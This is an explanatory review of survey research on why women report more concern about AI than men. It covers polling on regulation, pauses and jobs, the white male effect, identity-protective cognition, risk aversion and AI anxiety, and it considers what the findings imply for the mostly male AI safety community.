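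Extinction is the risk the AI safety community cares about most, but it is also the one on which the public gender gap is hardest to determine. YouGov's article on its poll does not give separate figures for men and women on extinction, and *The Argument*, the magazine that ran the voter survey, reserves its full breakdown for paying subscribers. The closest substitutes are the British question on loss of human agency and the American study's items on superintelligence and ceding control, where the gap was small or absent. The 12-point gap in general concern about AI may therefore not carry over to extinction.

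Women and men gave similar answers to poll questions about AI regulation. In Quinnipiac's poll, 75% of women and 72% of men thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 77% of women and 76% of men said businesses were not open enough about their use of it. On political advertising, 38% of women and 37% of men wanted a federal ban on AI-generated images and audio.

The gaps were larger when Quinnipiac asked about particular things being built or used. More women than men opposed an AI data centre in their community (72% vs. 58%), the military using AI to select targets (55% vs. 48%), and the use of AI in military surveillance (47% vs. 41%). *The Gender Trust Gap in AI* (George and Manalese, 2025) describes a similar reluctance in the 2025 Carnegie California AI Survey. In that survey, 8% of women and 16% of men supported the government using AI for decisions about them or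 their communities, and 15% of women and 23% of men supported it for safety and emergency services. Fewer women than men also supported a state policy to teach AI literacy in schools (38% vs. 53%).

These results suggest that women and men largely agree that governments should do more to control AI, but disagree about where AI is welcome. They could agree or disagree about a pause in development, since it is both a form of regulation and a rejection of the technology.

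The few statements about a pause that mention gender match the pattern for general worry about AI. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with links to effective altruism, polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023 on a pause in some AI research, on regulation and on the risk of extinction. Researchers who ran a series of similar surveys have said that women were more supportive than men of a pause and of regulation, and more likely to expect harm from AI.

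Support for a pause depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt, reports in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* that 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could show that it was safe. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, 66% preferred mandatory safety standards and 21% an outright ban on more powerful systems. A gender gap on one of these questions might not appear on the other, because people who favour a pause when it is the only restriction offered may prefer standards when given the choice.

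### Other countries and younger people

The gap also appears outside the United States and Britain. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a survey of nine countries in which men were more positive about AI than women in every country. Between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know whether AI was a good thing. Being less positive about AI doesn't necessarily mean being more afraid of it, but Stephany and Duszynski cite a Swedish study by Stöhr, Ou and Malmström (2024) that did ask university students about their concerns and found that men had fewer about chatbots.

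Young men were at least as negative about AI as young women in a survey of American voters that The Washington Times (2026) reported in March. AI's net favourability was minus 44 among men aged 18 to 34 and minus 41 among women of the same age, but plus 2 among men over 50. Pew found that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, including eight points in the last year.

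If the gap has closed among young adults, a national average may be a poor guide to the views of the people most likely to join the AI safety community, since most of AE Studio's alignment researchers were under 30. But the evidence is thin. It comes from one voter survey of favourability, which can reflect annoyance with poor AI-generated content as much as fear of catastrophe. The gap may also have closed because young men became as negative as young women already were.

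### How wording and "don't know" answers change the gap

The next table shows each gap as women's percentage minus men's. The last column gives the gap without people who said they were not sure or gave no answer. The Maryland poll has dashes because Grutzik's summary gives only the "very concerned" answers.

| Answer | Source | Women | Men | Gap in points | Gap without "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
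| AI will do more harm than good in health care | Quinnipiac University | 53% | 36% | 17 | 19 |
| Very concerned about AI replacing jobs (Maryland) | Grutzik | 67% | 50% | 17 | – |
| Very concerned about education (Maryland) | Grutzik | 72% | 56% | 16 | – |
| Oppose an AI data centre in their community | Quinnipiac University | 72% | 58% | 14 | 17 |
| Very concerned about AI in general | Quinnipiac University | 44% | 32% | 12 | 12 |
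| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University | 61% | 49% | 12 | 16 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | Pew Research Center | 68% | 58% | 10 | 13 |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | Quinnipiac University | 74% | 65% | 9 | 9 |
| AI will affect society negatively | Pew Research Center | 43% | 36% | 7 | 10 |
| Oppose the military using AI to select targets | Quinnipiac University | 55% | 48% | 7 | 12 |
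| AI will affect me negatively | Pew Research Center | 33% | 27% | 6 | 10 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University | 75% | 72% | 3 | 7 |
| Very concerned about identity theft (Maryland) | Grutzik | 84% | 82% | 2 | – |
| Ban AI-generated material in political ads | Quinnipiac University | 38% | 37% | 1 | 2 |
| Very concerned about misinformation (Maryland) | Grutzik | 84% | 87% | −3 | – |

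Gaps of up to about 7 points in the Quinnipiac and Maryland polls, or about 3 points in the Pew survey, could be due to chance. Most rows show gaps well above these limits, always in the same direction.

Leaving out the undecided widens nearly every gap, because women were usually more likely to be undecided. The gap on regulation grows most in proportion to its size. It more than doubles among people with a view, because men were more likely to say the government was already doing enough (17% against 10%) and women more often had no opinion. The calculation assumes that undecided women would divide as other women do if pressed. They might not, since people often say "not sure" because they lean less strongly either way.

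The size of the gap also depends on which answer a pollster reports. On military targeting, women and men differ by 7 points in opposition but 13 points in support (29% of women, 42% of men). In the Carnegie survey, only 18% of Californian women thought AI would improve the state's economy, half the share of men, but George and Manalese note that women more often answered "don't know" on nearly all the questions about work and the economy. Some of the women who didn't expect an improvement were undecided, so counting them all as worried would exaggerate the gap.

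"Don't know" answers are also more common among women when the question isn't about worry. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether the United States or China was ahead in developing AI, and 37% of women and 29% of men were not sure. Women may know less about the subject, and they do report having heard less about AI. Men may also be more willing to give an opinion with the same knowledge, and Quinnipiac's poll offers some support for this explanation. Men were nearly twice as likely as women to be very confident that they could tell a real video from an AI-generated fake (23% against 12%), yet 28% of men and 27% of women had shared a video and later discovered that it was made with AI.

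## What is the white male effect, and does it hold for AI?

Women were more worried than men about nuclear power, pollution and many other hazards long before pollsters asked about AI. In the early 1990s, American researchers noticed that much of this gap came from white men, who saw less risk than white women or people of other races. Psychologists now call this the white male effect. If it holds for AI, the field's leaders, who are largely white men, might underrate AI's dangers.

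### The original surveys

*Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) analysed a telephone survey of 1,512 English-speaking Americans from the winter of 1992–93. Respondents rated the health risk that 25 hazards posed to the American public, from 1 (almost no risk) to 4 (high risk). The hazards included nuclear waste, pesticides in food, genetically engineered bacteria, cigarettes, street drugs and storms.

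| Group | People | Average rating of the 25 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 616 | 2.8 |
| White women | 659 | 3.1 |
| Non-white men | 97 | 3.1 |
| Non-white women | 117 | 3.3 |

White men gave significantly lower ratings than white women and non-white women for all 25 hazards, and lower ratings than non-white men for 20 of them. Non-white men and women differed significantly on only one, stress, so Flynn and colleagues concluded that the gender gap was largely confined to white people. That conclusion is weaker than the main result because non-white women's overall average was a little higher than non-white men's, and with only 214 people in the two groups, the survey could easily have missed a modest gap.

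The difference between white men and everyone else was consistent but not huge. Being a white man correlated at 0.33 with the overall rating, accounting for about 11% of the variation between people. The link barely changed (0.31) after controlling for education, income, age, politics, having children at home, feeling in control of one's health and the importance people gave to technology.

Flynn and colleagues then looked at which white men were responsible for the gap. They removed white men one at a time, starting with the lowest risk ratings, until the average of those remaining matched that of everyone else. They had to remove 246 men, 40% of the white men in the sample. Later papers usually put the share at about 30%.

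These 246 men were more likely than the other respondents to have a degree (43% against 26%) and to call themselves conservative (48% against 33%). More of them trusted government and industry to manage technological risks (48% against 31%) and trusted the experts who build and regulate nuclear plants (63% against 40%). Half of them rejected the idea that local residents should be able to close a badly run nuclear plant, compared with a quarter of the others. They were about the same age as the other respondents.

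The method cannot show that a distinct type of unworried white man produced the whole effect. If a group's average is lower than everyone else's, removing enough of its lowest scorers will always close the gap. Suppose white men's ratings followed the same bell curve as everyone else's, shifted down by half a standard deviation. Every white man would be slightly less worried than his counterpart, with no special subgroup, yet removing the lowest 30% would make the averages equal. The survey also found 124 women and non-white men whose ratings were as low as those of the 246 white men. The comparison of attitudes is more informative than the percentage because it shows how the least worried white men differed from other people.

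Finucane and colleagues repeated the exercise with more non-white respondents in *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (2000). According to Bennett's Science News article *Risky Business*, they asked 1,204 American adults about 13 threats to themselves and their families and 27 hazards to the public. Women and non-white people rated all the personal threats and nearly all the public ones higher than white men did.

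Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004), in *Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk*, analysed the same survey, which ran from September 1997 to February 1998. White men gave lower risk ratings than the other three groups on 18 of the 19 hazards. The exception was motor vehicles, which white and non-white men rated about equally. This time, the averages matched only after removing the lowest-scoring 48% of white men, so the least worried white men were not a small fringe.

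### Power, trust and benefit

Flynn and colleagues doubted that biology could explain the effect, because any biological difference between the sexes should also appear among non-white people. They suggested that white men may worry less because they run many hazardous industries and profit from them. Women and non-white men have less say over these technologies, gain less from them and may be more exposed when something goes wrong.

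Flynn and colleagues also had evidence against the simpler explanation that white men know more about science. Women who were physical scientists rated nuclear technologies as riskier than their male colleagues did, so the gender gap persisted among people who understood the subject.

Satterfield and colleagues tested part of the power-based explanation. They asked whether people felt discriminated against, felt that their world was falling apart, had missed out on economic growth, had little control over risks to their health, were in poor health, or had poor medical care. People who felt vulnerable in these ways rated hazards as riskier, as did people who believed that minorities bear an unfair share of pollution. But race and gender still predicted the ratings after the researchers accounted for these feelings and beliefs, so feeling vulnerable explains only part of the gap.

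The psychologist Margo Wilson told Bennett that the surveys could not rule out biology. She and her colleague Martin Daly had argued that young, single men may have evolved to ignore certain dangers because daring attracts mates. She thought questions about nuclear power were a poor test of that idea, because nuclear power is too recent for evolution to have shaped how people respond to it. She also said that culture can hide a real sex difference. For example, women in Chicago kill other women more often than men in England kill other men, but in every culture she and Daly studied, men killed men more often than women killed women. A small gender gap among non-white Americans does not rule out a role for biology, but it does mean that biology alone cannot explain why white men differ from other men.

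### Identity-protective cognition

In Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, the explanation is that people judge evidence of danger partly by what it would mean for their own group. Identity-protective cognition is the tendency to credit or dismiss such evidence according to whether it threatens one's group or way of life. The argument has four steps:

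1. People differ in how they think society should work. On one scale, hierarchists think that rank, sex and similar traits should determine people's roles, while egalitarians want to remove such distinctions. On the other, individualists expect people to look after themselves, while solidarists think society should look after its members.
2. Each outlook gives esteem to particular roles. Among hierarchists, men gain standing by running businesses or protecting their families with a gun, and women by being mothers.
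3. Calling an activity dangerous gives the government a reason to restrict it and casts blame on the people known for it.
4. People whose standing depends on the activity therefore have a motive to doubt the danger, and they tend to trust others who share their values and doubt it too. People with the opposite outlook have a motive to believe it.

On this account, white men aren't generally less fearful than other people. Many of them hold hierarchical and individualist views, and such men worry less about pollution and nuclear power because these hazards come from the industries that give them their standing. Unlike the power account, this one predicts that the gender gap should be large among hierarchists, small among egalitarians, and reversed for any hazard that threatens or supports the standing of hierarchical women.

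Kahan and colleagues tested this with a telephone survey of 1,844 American adults in the summer of 2004, including extra interviews with African Americans. They measured worldviews with 32 statements and divided people at the middle of each scale. 49% of white men were both hierarchical and individualist, compared with 31% of white women, 11% of Black women and 8% of Black men. The survey figures here come from a draft, *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2005), which the team revised substantially before publication. The next table gives average concern about environmental risk, based on questions about nuclear power, global warming and pollution. Higher numbers mean more concern.

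| Worldview | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 2.61 | 2.90 | 3.21 | 3.31 |
| Hierarchical solidarist | 2.80 | 3.07 | 3.33 | 3.27 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 3.10 | 3.28 | 3.25 | 3.30 |
| Egalitarian solidarist | 3.23 | 3.35 | 3.38 | 3.34 |

White men's concern rises steeply from the top row to the bottom, while Black respondents' concern hardly changes. Among white people, the gender gap shrinks from 0.29 to 0.12, and the 0.12 gap is small enough to be due to chance. The team had predicted little or no gap among egalitarian individualists, but the gap there (0.18) was statistically significant. The top-row averages for Black respondents are uncertain, since 8% of 153 Black men is about a dozen people.

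The regressions, which estimate the link between each trait and concern while holding the others constant, led to a similar result. Being a woman had a standardised coefficient of 0.14, which can be read much like a correlation. Adding the two worldview scales reduced it only to 0.11, but removed the link with being Black entirely. Concern was lower among people with more hierarchical views, and it fell faster with hierarchy among men than among women. When the team replaced the worldview scales with a single variable marking white hierarchical men, the coefficient for being a woman dropped to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the remaining men and women did not differ detectably. However, white hierarchical men made up 68% of the white men in the survey, so the result is less surprising than it sounds.

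In the most distinctive test, the team asked whether women who have abortions put their health in danger. They expected hierarchical women to agree most, because abortion threatens the esteem their way of life gives to motherhood. Among white hierarchical individualists, women were more worried than men (2.88 against 2.55), while egalitarian individualists showed no significant gap. A general tendency for women to be more fearful than men would not produce this pattern. But Black respondents were more worried about abortion than white respondents even after controlling for worldview, which the theory did not predict.

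The survey was taken at a single point in time, so it cannot show that worldviews cause perceptions of risk, and the draft did not identify the mental process that would connect them. Another reason for caution is that the worldview scales overlap with political views. In the environmental analysis, adding the scales reduced the coefficient for being conservative from −0.19 to −0.06, which could mean either that worldviews underlie political views or that the scales measure much the same thing as political views.

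### Exceptions to the effect

According to Kahan and colleagues' draft, a 2003 study by Palmer found that Taiwanese-American men, like white men, rated health and technology risks lower than white women, Taiwanese-American women, African Americans and Mexican Americans did. The explanation based on power does not easily fit this result, since Taiwanese-American men do not run American industry or government. An explanation based on worldviews could fit if enough Taiwanese-American men were individualists. The result matters for AI because so many people in computing have Asian backgrounds.

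A gender gap also exists among non-white Americans, but it is smaller and less consistent than the gap among white Americans. Satterfield and colleagues found that African-American and Hispanic women gave higher average ratings than men of the same group on 13 of 19 hazards, but Asian women did so on only 5. Non-white women as a group gave significantly higher ratings than non-white men on 10 hazards, or on 2 under a stricter statistical test.

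Flynn and colleagues mention a Canadian survey in which women gave higher risk ratings than men to 37 of 38 hazards, all except heart pacemakers, so the gender gap is not unique to the United States. The survey does not show that white men cause the gap in Canada, and there is no strong reason to expect the same racial pattern in countries with different histories and different ideas about which men should be in charge.

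The least worried white men also worry more than other people about some risks. In a 2013 post on his research group's website, Cultural Cognition, Kahan compared white men who were both hierarchical and individualist with everyone else in a new national sample. These men, about a sixth of the population, were far less worried about climate change but more worried about gun restrictions, government regulation, legalising marijuana and privately owned drones. The two groups differed little on childhood vaccines, which worried hardly anyone, or on genetically modified food, which worried both groups. Low concern about one technology therefore does not reliably predict how the same men will react to another.

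### Gender and race in opinion about AI

The Pew and Quinnipiac figures in the previous section compare all men with all women, so they can't show whether the white male effect holds for AI. Men of every race might worry less than women of the same race, or white men might worry less than everyone else, with the other groups about equally worried. To show that the effect holds, a poll would have to report white men separately from other men.

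In Quinnipiac's poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about AI. If a white male effect explained the whole gap, non-white men would be as concerned as women. Assuming six in ten men are white, 24% of white men would then have to be very concerned (0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 44 = 32), 20 points fewer than other men. A poll of about 1,400 people would include roughly 280 non-white men, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so a gap that large would be easy to detect. If women were instead 12 points more concerned than men in every racial group, AI would have a gender gap but no white male effect.

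*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing the theory behind the effect. In spring 2021 the researchers surveyed 3,524 American adults online, along with 425 students, most of whom worked in technology, on an online master's programme at Georgia Tech. They measured individualism and egalitarianism with questions adapted from Kahan's, and asked whether AI would benefit the respondent and society, and whether people should use it, manage it carefully and regulate it.

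The team's full model, which linked people's answers directly to their individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology, explained 27% of the variation in how much they expected to benefit from AI. Without those direct links, it explained 13%. Individualists supported AI more, as they had supported other technologies. Egalitarians also tended to support it more, although they had been more worried about nuclear power and pollution. The researchers suggested that egalitarians may have hoped automated systems would weaken unfair hierarchies. Men were, as usual, more positive about AI than women.

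The technology workers are an interesting comparison for a mostly male field. About 81% of students on the programme were men, while 48% of the respondents were Asian and 41% were white. The respondents were more egalitarian and less individualist than the public, but much more supportive of using AI, by 1.17 points on a five-point scale. They supported government regulation as much as the public did, and careful management slightly more. Part of their enthusiasm might come from their careers in computing, as identity-protective cognition would suggest, but the evidence was mixed. They were more positive than the public about automating work and about self-driving cars, but slightly less positive about personalised recommendations, even though these are also a large source of profit for technology companies.

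O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' study cannot settle whether white men are distinctive, because they entered race and gender as separate variables. Their model estimates how men differ from women and how white people differ from others, but not whether being both white and male is associated with any difference beyond those two combined. They also analysed hierarchical and individualist worldviews separately, whereas Kahan's argument concerns people who hold both.

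Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, found a clearer break with the pattern in the 2004 survey, where conservatives had seen less environmental risk than liberals. In the first of five experiments, they recruited 400 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read about the benefits and risks of AI, including the possibility that it might develop its own goals and hurt people, then rated the risk of relying on AI from 0 to 100. Socially conservative people saw more risk in AI for medical diagnosis (standardised coefficient 0.14) and in driverless cars (0.22). For AI in general, the link was weaker and could be due to chance.

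Castelo and Ward argue that conservatives are more sensitive to threats in general. This doesn't explain why conservatives worry less than liberals about climate change. Identity-protective cognition can explain both results if conservatives see climate policy as an attack on industry but see driverless cars as a break with familiar ways of living. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found some support for this idea. Conservatives were less supportive of AI in general but more supportive of using it to predict crime and in autonomous weapons, uses that serve the police and the armed forces.

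In Castelo and Ward's data, women rated the risk of AI higher than men did after controlling for conservatism, age, education and income. The gap was 11 points for medical diagnosis, 10 for driverless cars and 7 for AI in general. Conservatives were the most worried people in the sample, but they should have been the least worried if the gap came from conservative men playing down risk, as it seemed to for the environment.

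All these AI data date from 2021 or earlier, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Few people had knowingly used AI at the time, and in O'Shaughnessy's survey the public's answers varied little from one use of AI to another. Since then, public worry has risen sharply, and political divisions over AI may have changed too. The results are best read as a record of early opinion about AI, which differed from opinion about nuclear power.

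More recent polling also differs from the 1994 study in how age relates to men's views. The least worried white men in the 1994 study were no older or younger than everyone else. In the voter survey reported by The Washington Times, men's views of AI varied greatly with age, and young men were about as negative as young women. If the gender gap in views of AI comes mainly from older men, the white male effect describes it poorly.

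### What the effect predicts for the AI safety community

The AI safety community is mostly male, and its members have spent two decades trying to persuade a sceptical world that AI could cause a catastrophe such as mass death or loss of human control. A simple reading of the white male effect predicts the opposite, that a community of white men would play down the dangers of AI.

The explanation based on power and benefit fits the technology workers in O'Shaughnessy's survey, who stood to gain from AI and supported it, but it fits alignment researchers poorly. Some of them work at OpenAI and Anthropic, where they help create the technology and benefit from its success, yet their job is to take seriously the possibility that it will be disastrous.

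The white male effect is a difference in averages. In the two surveys by Slovic's group, between 52% and 60% of white men were, as a group, as worried as everyone else, and a small field can easily recruit from these men. This explains how a white male community could be alarmed, but not why the alarm centres on extinction.

Identity-protective cognition offers a more specific answer. People in the AI safety community may gain standing by noticing dangers that others miss and by having the technical skill to prevent them. A warning about uncontrollable AI makes both more valuable. A warning that they have overlooked discrimination threatens their standing, so they might look harder for reasons to doubt it. The community would then be highly alarmed about some risks and dismissive of others, much like the men in Kahan's 2013 data who feared drones but not climate change.

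But the same theory could explain the opposite result just as easily. If AI researchers had dismissed catastrophic risk, one could say that they were protecting the prestige of the technology they build. Because the theory can fit either outcome after the fact, its fit with the one that occurred is only weak evidence for it. A proper test would measure the worldviews of people in the field and what earns them respect from their colleagues, use the answers to predict which AI risks they will dismiss, and only then ask them about the risks.

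## Why might women see more risk in AI?

*Explaining Women's Skepticism toward Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues in the journal PNAS Nexus, proposes two possible causes of the gap. Women may be more risk-averse, meaning they more often prefer a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average payoff. They may also be more exposed to harm from AI, particularly through their jobs. According to Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk*, the paper appeared on 20 January 2026, but the team collected its data in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release.

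The 3,049 respondents were American and Canadian members of YouGov's survey panel. They rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds* gives the averages as 4.87 for women and 4.38 for men. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) reports that women are 11% more likely to think the risks outweigh the benefits, but 11% is how much higher women's average rating is (0.49 ÷ 4.38). Both averages are just below the middle of the scale. The gap is about as large as the gender gap in attitudes to international trade, where women are more protectionist.

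### The lottery question and the measure of job exposure

To measure risk aversion, the researchers offered respondents an imaginary choice between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so people who take the certain money probably dislike the uncertainty. The researchers classed them as risk-averse and the others as risk-takers. Women chose the certain $1,000 significantly more often than men across education levels.

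Among risk-takers, women and men rated AI about equally risky, but among risk-averse people, women rated it clearly riskier than men did. Risk aversion therefore seems to matter, but the larger number of risk-averse women cannot explain the whole gap. If it did, risk-averse women and men would give similar ratings. For example, if 75% of women and 60% of men chose the guaranteed money, and risk-averse people of either gender rated AI one point riskier than risk-takers did, women's average would be only 0.15 points higher than men's, less than a third of the actual gap.

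Some of the remaining gap may exist because the question measures risk aversion crudely. One person might give up the gamble for no less than $950 and another for as little as $400, but both would choose the certain $1,000. If more women than men resemble the second person, the women in the risk-averse group are more cautious on average than the men in it. A thousand dollars also matters more to someone without savings, so the choice partly reflects people's finances.

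The researchers mainly used education to measure exposure to AI, assuming that more educated people adapt to it more easily. They also checked their results against ratings of each occupation's exposure. Less educated respondents saw more risk in AI, and among people without a university degree, women's jobs were more exposed than men's.

Education does not easily explain the gender gap, however. PsyPost notes that women are rapidly overtaking men in education after secondary school, so if degrees protect people, women as a group should be getting safer. Women also rated AI as riskier than men with the same education did. Exposure could still explain part of the gap if women and men with the same schooling do different jobs. But among risk-averse people, men's ratings depended somewhat more on exposure than women's did.

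### What the experiment randomised

The team also ran a preregistered experiment in which respondents read about an employer considering generative AI. The researchers varied the chance that adopting it would create more jobs than it destroyed, from 100% down to 30%. At 100%, women and men supported adoption about equally. Support fell more among women as the odds worsened. At 30%, it averaged 2.63 out of 5 among women and 2.98 among men. Magistro told Northeastern Global News that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty".

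Because the researchers randomised the odds, the experiment is good evidence that worse odds lower support, and lower it more among women. They could not randomise gender, job or willingness to take risks, so the links between these traits and views of AI are correlations. Women may have reacted more strongly because they were more risk-averse, but they may also have expected to lose their own jobs, cared more about colleagues who would lose theirs, or trusted the employer less.

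The experiment also changed two things at once. A 30% chance of job gains is both less certain than a guarantee and a worse prospect. In one sense it is more certain than a 50% chance, because the employer will probably not add jobs. A cleaner test of aversion to uncertainty would keep the average number of jobs the same, for example by comparing 50 new jobs for certain with an even chance of 100 or none. If women preferred the certain 50 more strongly than men did, the evidence for Magistro's interpretation would be much stronger.

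The gap closed only when there was a 100% chance of more jobs, which few people expect and an employer can hardly promise. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* describes a survey in which respondents generally thought AI would raise companies' profits, but few thought it would raise workers' wages or hiring. The gap is therefore likely to persist outside the experiment, even if Magistro is right about its cause.

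### How much more risk-averse are women?

In reviews of the research, the economist Julie Nelson has argued that average gender differences in risk aversion are small, depend on the task, and are often overstated. Some newer data fit her view. *Cross-national Dataset on Psychological, Cognitive, and Contextual Factors of Entrepreneurial Behavior* compares the risk scores of male and female business students in Mexico, Peru, Ecuador, Paraguay and Colombia, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. But the samples were small, ranging from 170 students in Mexico to 42 in Colombia. Even the Mexican sample, split evenly between women and men, would often miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

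According to an essay in Stanford Social Innovation Review, women are better described as "risk aware" than "risk averse", because they notice flaws in systems they did not build and weigh the stakes carefully. This could be a fair description of women's views on AI, where nobody knows the odds. It fits the lottery question less well, because that question states the odds and has no hidden flaws to notice.

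The best reply to Nelson is that a modest difference in risk aversion may be enough to explain the gap in views of AI, which is also modest. Women also rate some other hazards as slightly riskier than men do. *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* reports a survey of 2,169 people in Germany and Greece about radio-frequency electromagnetic fields, the radio waves that mobile phones use. Women's ratings were 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations higher than men's on three measures of risk. On one of these measures, the gap was 0.29 in Germany and 0.42 in Greece, so even if women are generally more cautious, local circumstances affect the size of the gap.

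Women are mostly no keener than men on rules that reduce AI risk, though we would expect them to be if they are more risk-averse. In *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight*, 63.5% of participants in Spain and 62.2% in Germany supported much stricter oversight, with essentially no difference between men and women. Quinnipiac's American poll on regulation had a similar result. Risk aversion may help explain why women object to a company's plans for AI, but it does not seem to make them want more government control of AI than men do.

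### Jobs and online abuse

Estimates of how exposed women's jobs are to AI conflict because they measure different things. A United Nations report described by Rogelberg (2025), in *AI in the workplace is nearly 3 times more likely to take*, found that women were nearly three times as likely as men to have their jobs automated by AI. The OECD estimates that women and men are about equally exposed overall, but exposure here can include jobs that AI makes more productive as well as jobs it replaces. Women are over-represented in clerical work, which is highly exposed, but under-represented in the most exposed occupations, such as engineers and chief executives.

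Exposure also depends on the technology. *The distribution of technology induced job loss*, which covers the whole population of Norway, found a particularly high risk of automation among less educated men. It called for further research on how generative AI affects this pattern. According to TechRepublic, Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution attributes women's exposure to AI to the work they do, not to their abilities. Office software has been reducing the need for administrative workers for decades, and he sees AI as accelerating that trend.

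Even a threefold difference in exposure might explain little of the gap in opinion. Suppose AI threatens the jobs of 9% of women and 3% of men, and people with threatened jobs rate AI two points riskier than everyone else. Women's average risk rating would then be 0.12 points higher than men's, about a quarter of the gap that Borwein and colleagues found. However, people may worry about their jobs whether or not an economist would class them as exposed. In Quinnipiac's poll, employed women were more concerned than employed men that AI would make their own job obsolete.

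Online abuse is another form of exposure. Brookings' *AI poses disproportionate risks to women* (2023) lists personal security among the main reasons for women's concern about AI, and notes that deepfakes mainly target women. Ulea's *Women are more sceptical of AI than men* (2026) mentions sexually explicit deepfakes as one way women have borne the brunt of AI. A woman who has seen this happen to a friend might well become warier of AI in general.

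Researchers could test this by asking people who have been targets of such abuse, and similar people who have not, about AI in general. The Maryland and British polls offer only hints that the effect is small, since women were not clearly more worried than men about identity theft or data privacy. Neither poll included a question specifically about sexual deepfakes, where one would expect the largest gap.

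### Familiarity, knowledge and anxiety

Women's lower use of AI, which some people think explains their greater worry about it, now looks like a minor cause at best. If it were the explanation, the gap in worry should shrink as women catch up. Yet American women remained more pessimistic in 2026, when Pew Research Center found that they had nearly caught up, and Enock and Margetts found a gap in Britain even after accounting for use. Familiarity may still matter more than these findings suggest, because men still use chatbots more often and attitudes may take time to change.

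Women's lower use of AI can also have causes other than unease. The Washington Times (2025) describes a national study by researchers at Georgetown University, Boston University and the University of Vermont that found women were more likely than men to obey workplace bans on AI tools. When employers explicitly allowed the tools, both women and men used them much more. Women in the study were also more concerned than men about ethics, fairness and transparency.

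Knowing more about AI does not clearly close the gender gap in using it. Stephany and Duszynski found that among British people who said they could explain AI in detail, 36% of men and 30% of women used it frequently. With only 761 people in the group, this difference could be due to chance. *Educational gaps and factors associated with artificial intelligence adoption among Egyptian periodontists* surveyed 275 specialists in gum disease and found that women and men had similar levels of knowledge and concern about AI. Shared professional training may have narrowed the differences, or the sample may have been too small to detect a modest gap.

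In *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, Russo, Romano and colleagues (2025) surveyed 335 adults about their use of AI, knowledge of it and anxiety about it. Almost all were Italian, and their average age was 30. They were a convenience sample, meaning people the researchers could easily reach. The researchers measured AI anxiety, or fear and apprehension about AI, with 21 statements such as "Learning how an AI technique/product works makes me anxious". Another 12 statements measured positive attitudes, and single questions covered use and self-rated knowledge. The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

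| Measure | Scale | Women | Men | Women compared with men, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI anxiety | 1 to 7 | 4.00 | 3.52 | 0.41 higher |
| Positive attitudes to AI | 1 to 5 | 2.97 | 3.40 | 0.57 lower |
| Use of AI | 1 to 7 | 3.21 | 4.37 | 0.61 lower |
| Self-rated knowledge of AI | 1 to 7 | 2.99 | 4.17 | 0.77 lower |

Women and men differed most in self-rated knowledge, but knowledge did not predict attitudes once the researchers accounted for anxiety, use and age. Greater use did predict more positive attitudes. For women and men with average anxiety and the same age, use and self-rated knowledge, the estimated gap in positive attitudes is about 0.18 points, compared with 0.43 before any adjustment, so these factors together account for more than half of the gap in this sample.

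The link between anxiety and attitudes was also stronger among men. With each extra point of anxiety, men's positive attitudes were 0.27 points lower and women's 0.13 points lower. The model predicts that women who score 2 on the anxiety scale are about 0.45 points less positive than men with the same score, and that there is no gap at a score of 5. Russo and colleagues suggest that women grow up seeing technology as a male domain, so their scepticism depends less on how anxious they feel. This is plausible, but the survey did not measure upbringing.

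Anxiety is also a weak explanation for seeing risk, because the two overlap so much. A person may be anxious because she thinks AI is dangerous, rather than the other way round. Russo and colleagues surveyed each participant only once and acknowledge that their study cannot establish causes. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review of psychiatric research, warns against treating sex differences in AI anxiety as simply biological, because they may vary with culture, occupation, education and experience of technology. It also describes growing anxiety, mostly about work, among young adults who often use generative AI. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that familiarity makes people less anxious.

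Women are more anxious than men about some aspects of AI and less anxious about others. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* reports gender differences on five of nine scales among about 1,150 people. Men were more anxious about interacting with AI and about AI replacing jobs (2.95 against 2.83). Women scored higher on "technoparanoia" (3.49 against 3.27) and on fear of a machine revolt (3.10 against 2.95). Fear of a revolt is the closest of these to the AI safety community's concerns, but the gap was only about 0.12 standard deviations. With nine comparisons, a result that weak could easily be due to chance.

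### Concern for other people

Women may also see more risk because they give more weight to harm to others, but a rough test from personality research points the other way. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, studied agreeableness, the tendency to be warm, cooperative and kind, on which women usually score higher than men. Among 298 Americans recruited online, more agreeable people had more positive attitudes to AI. This suggests that women's greater agreeableness should make them more favourable to AI than men.

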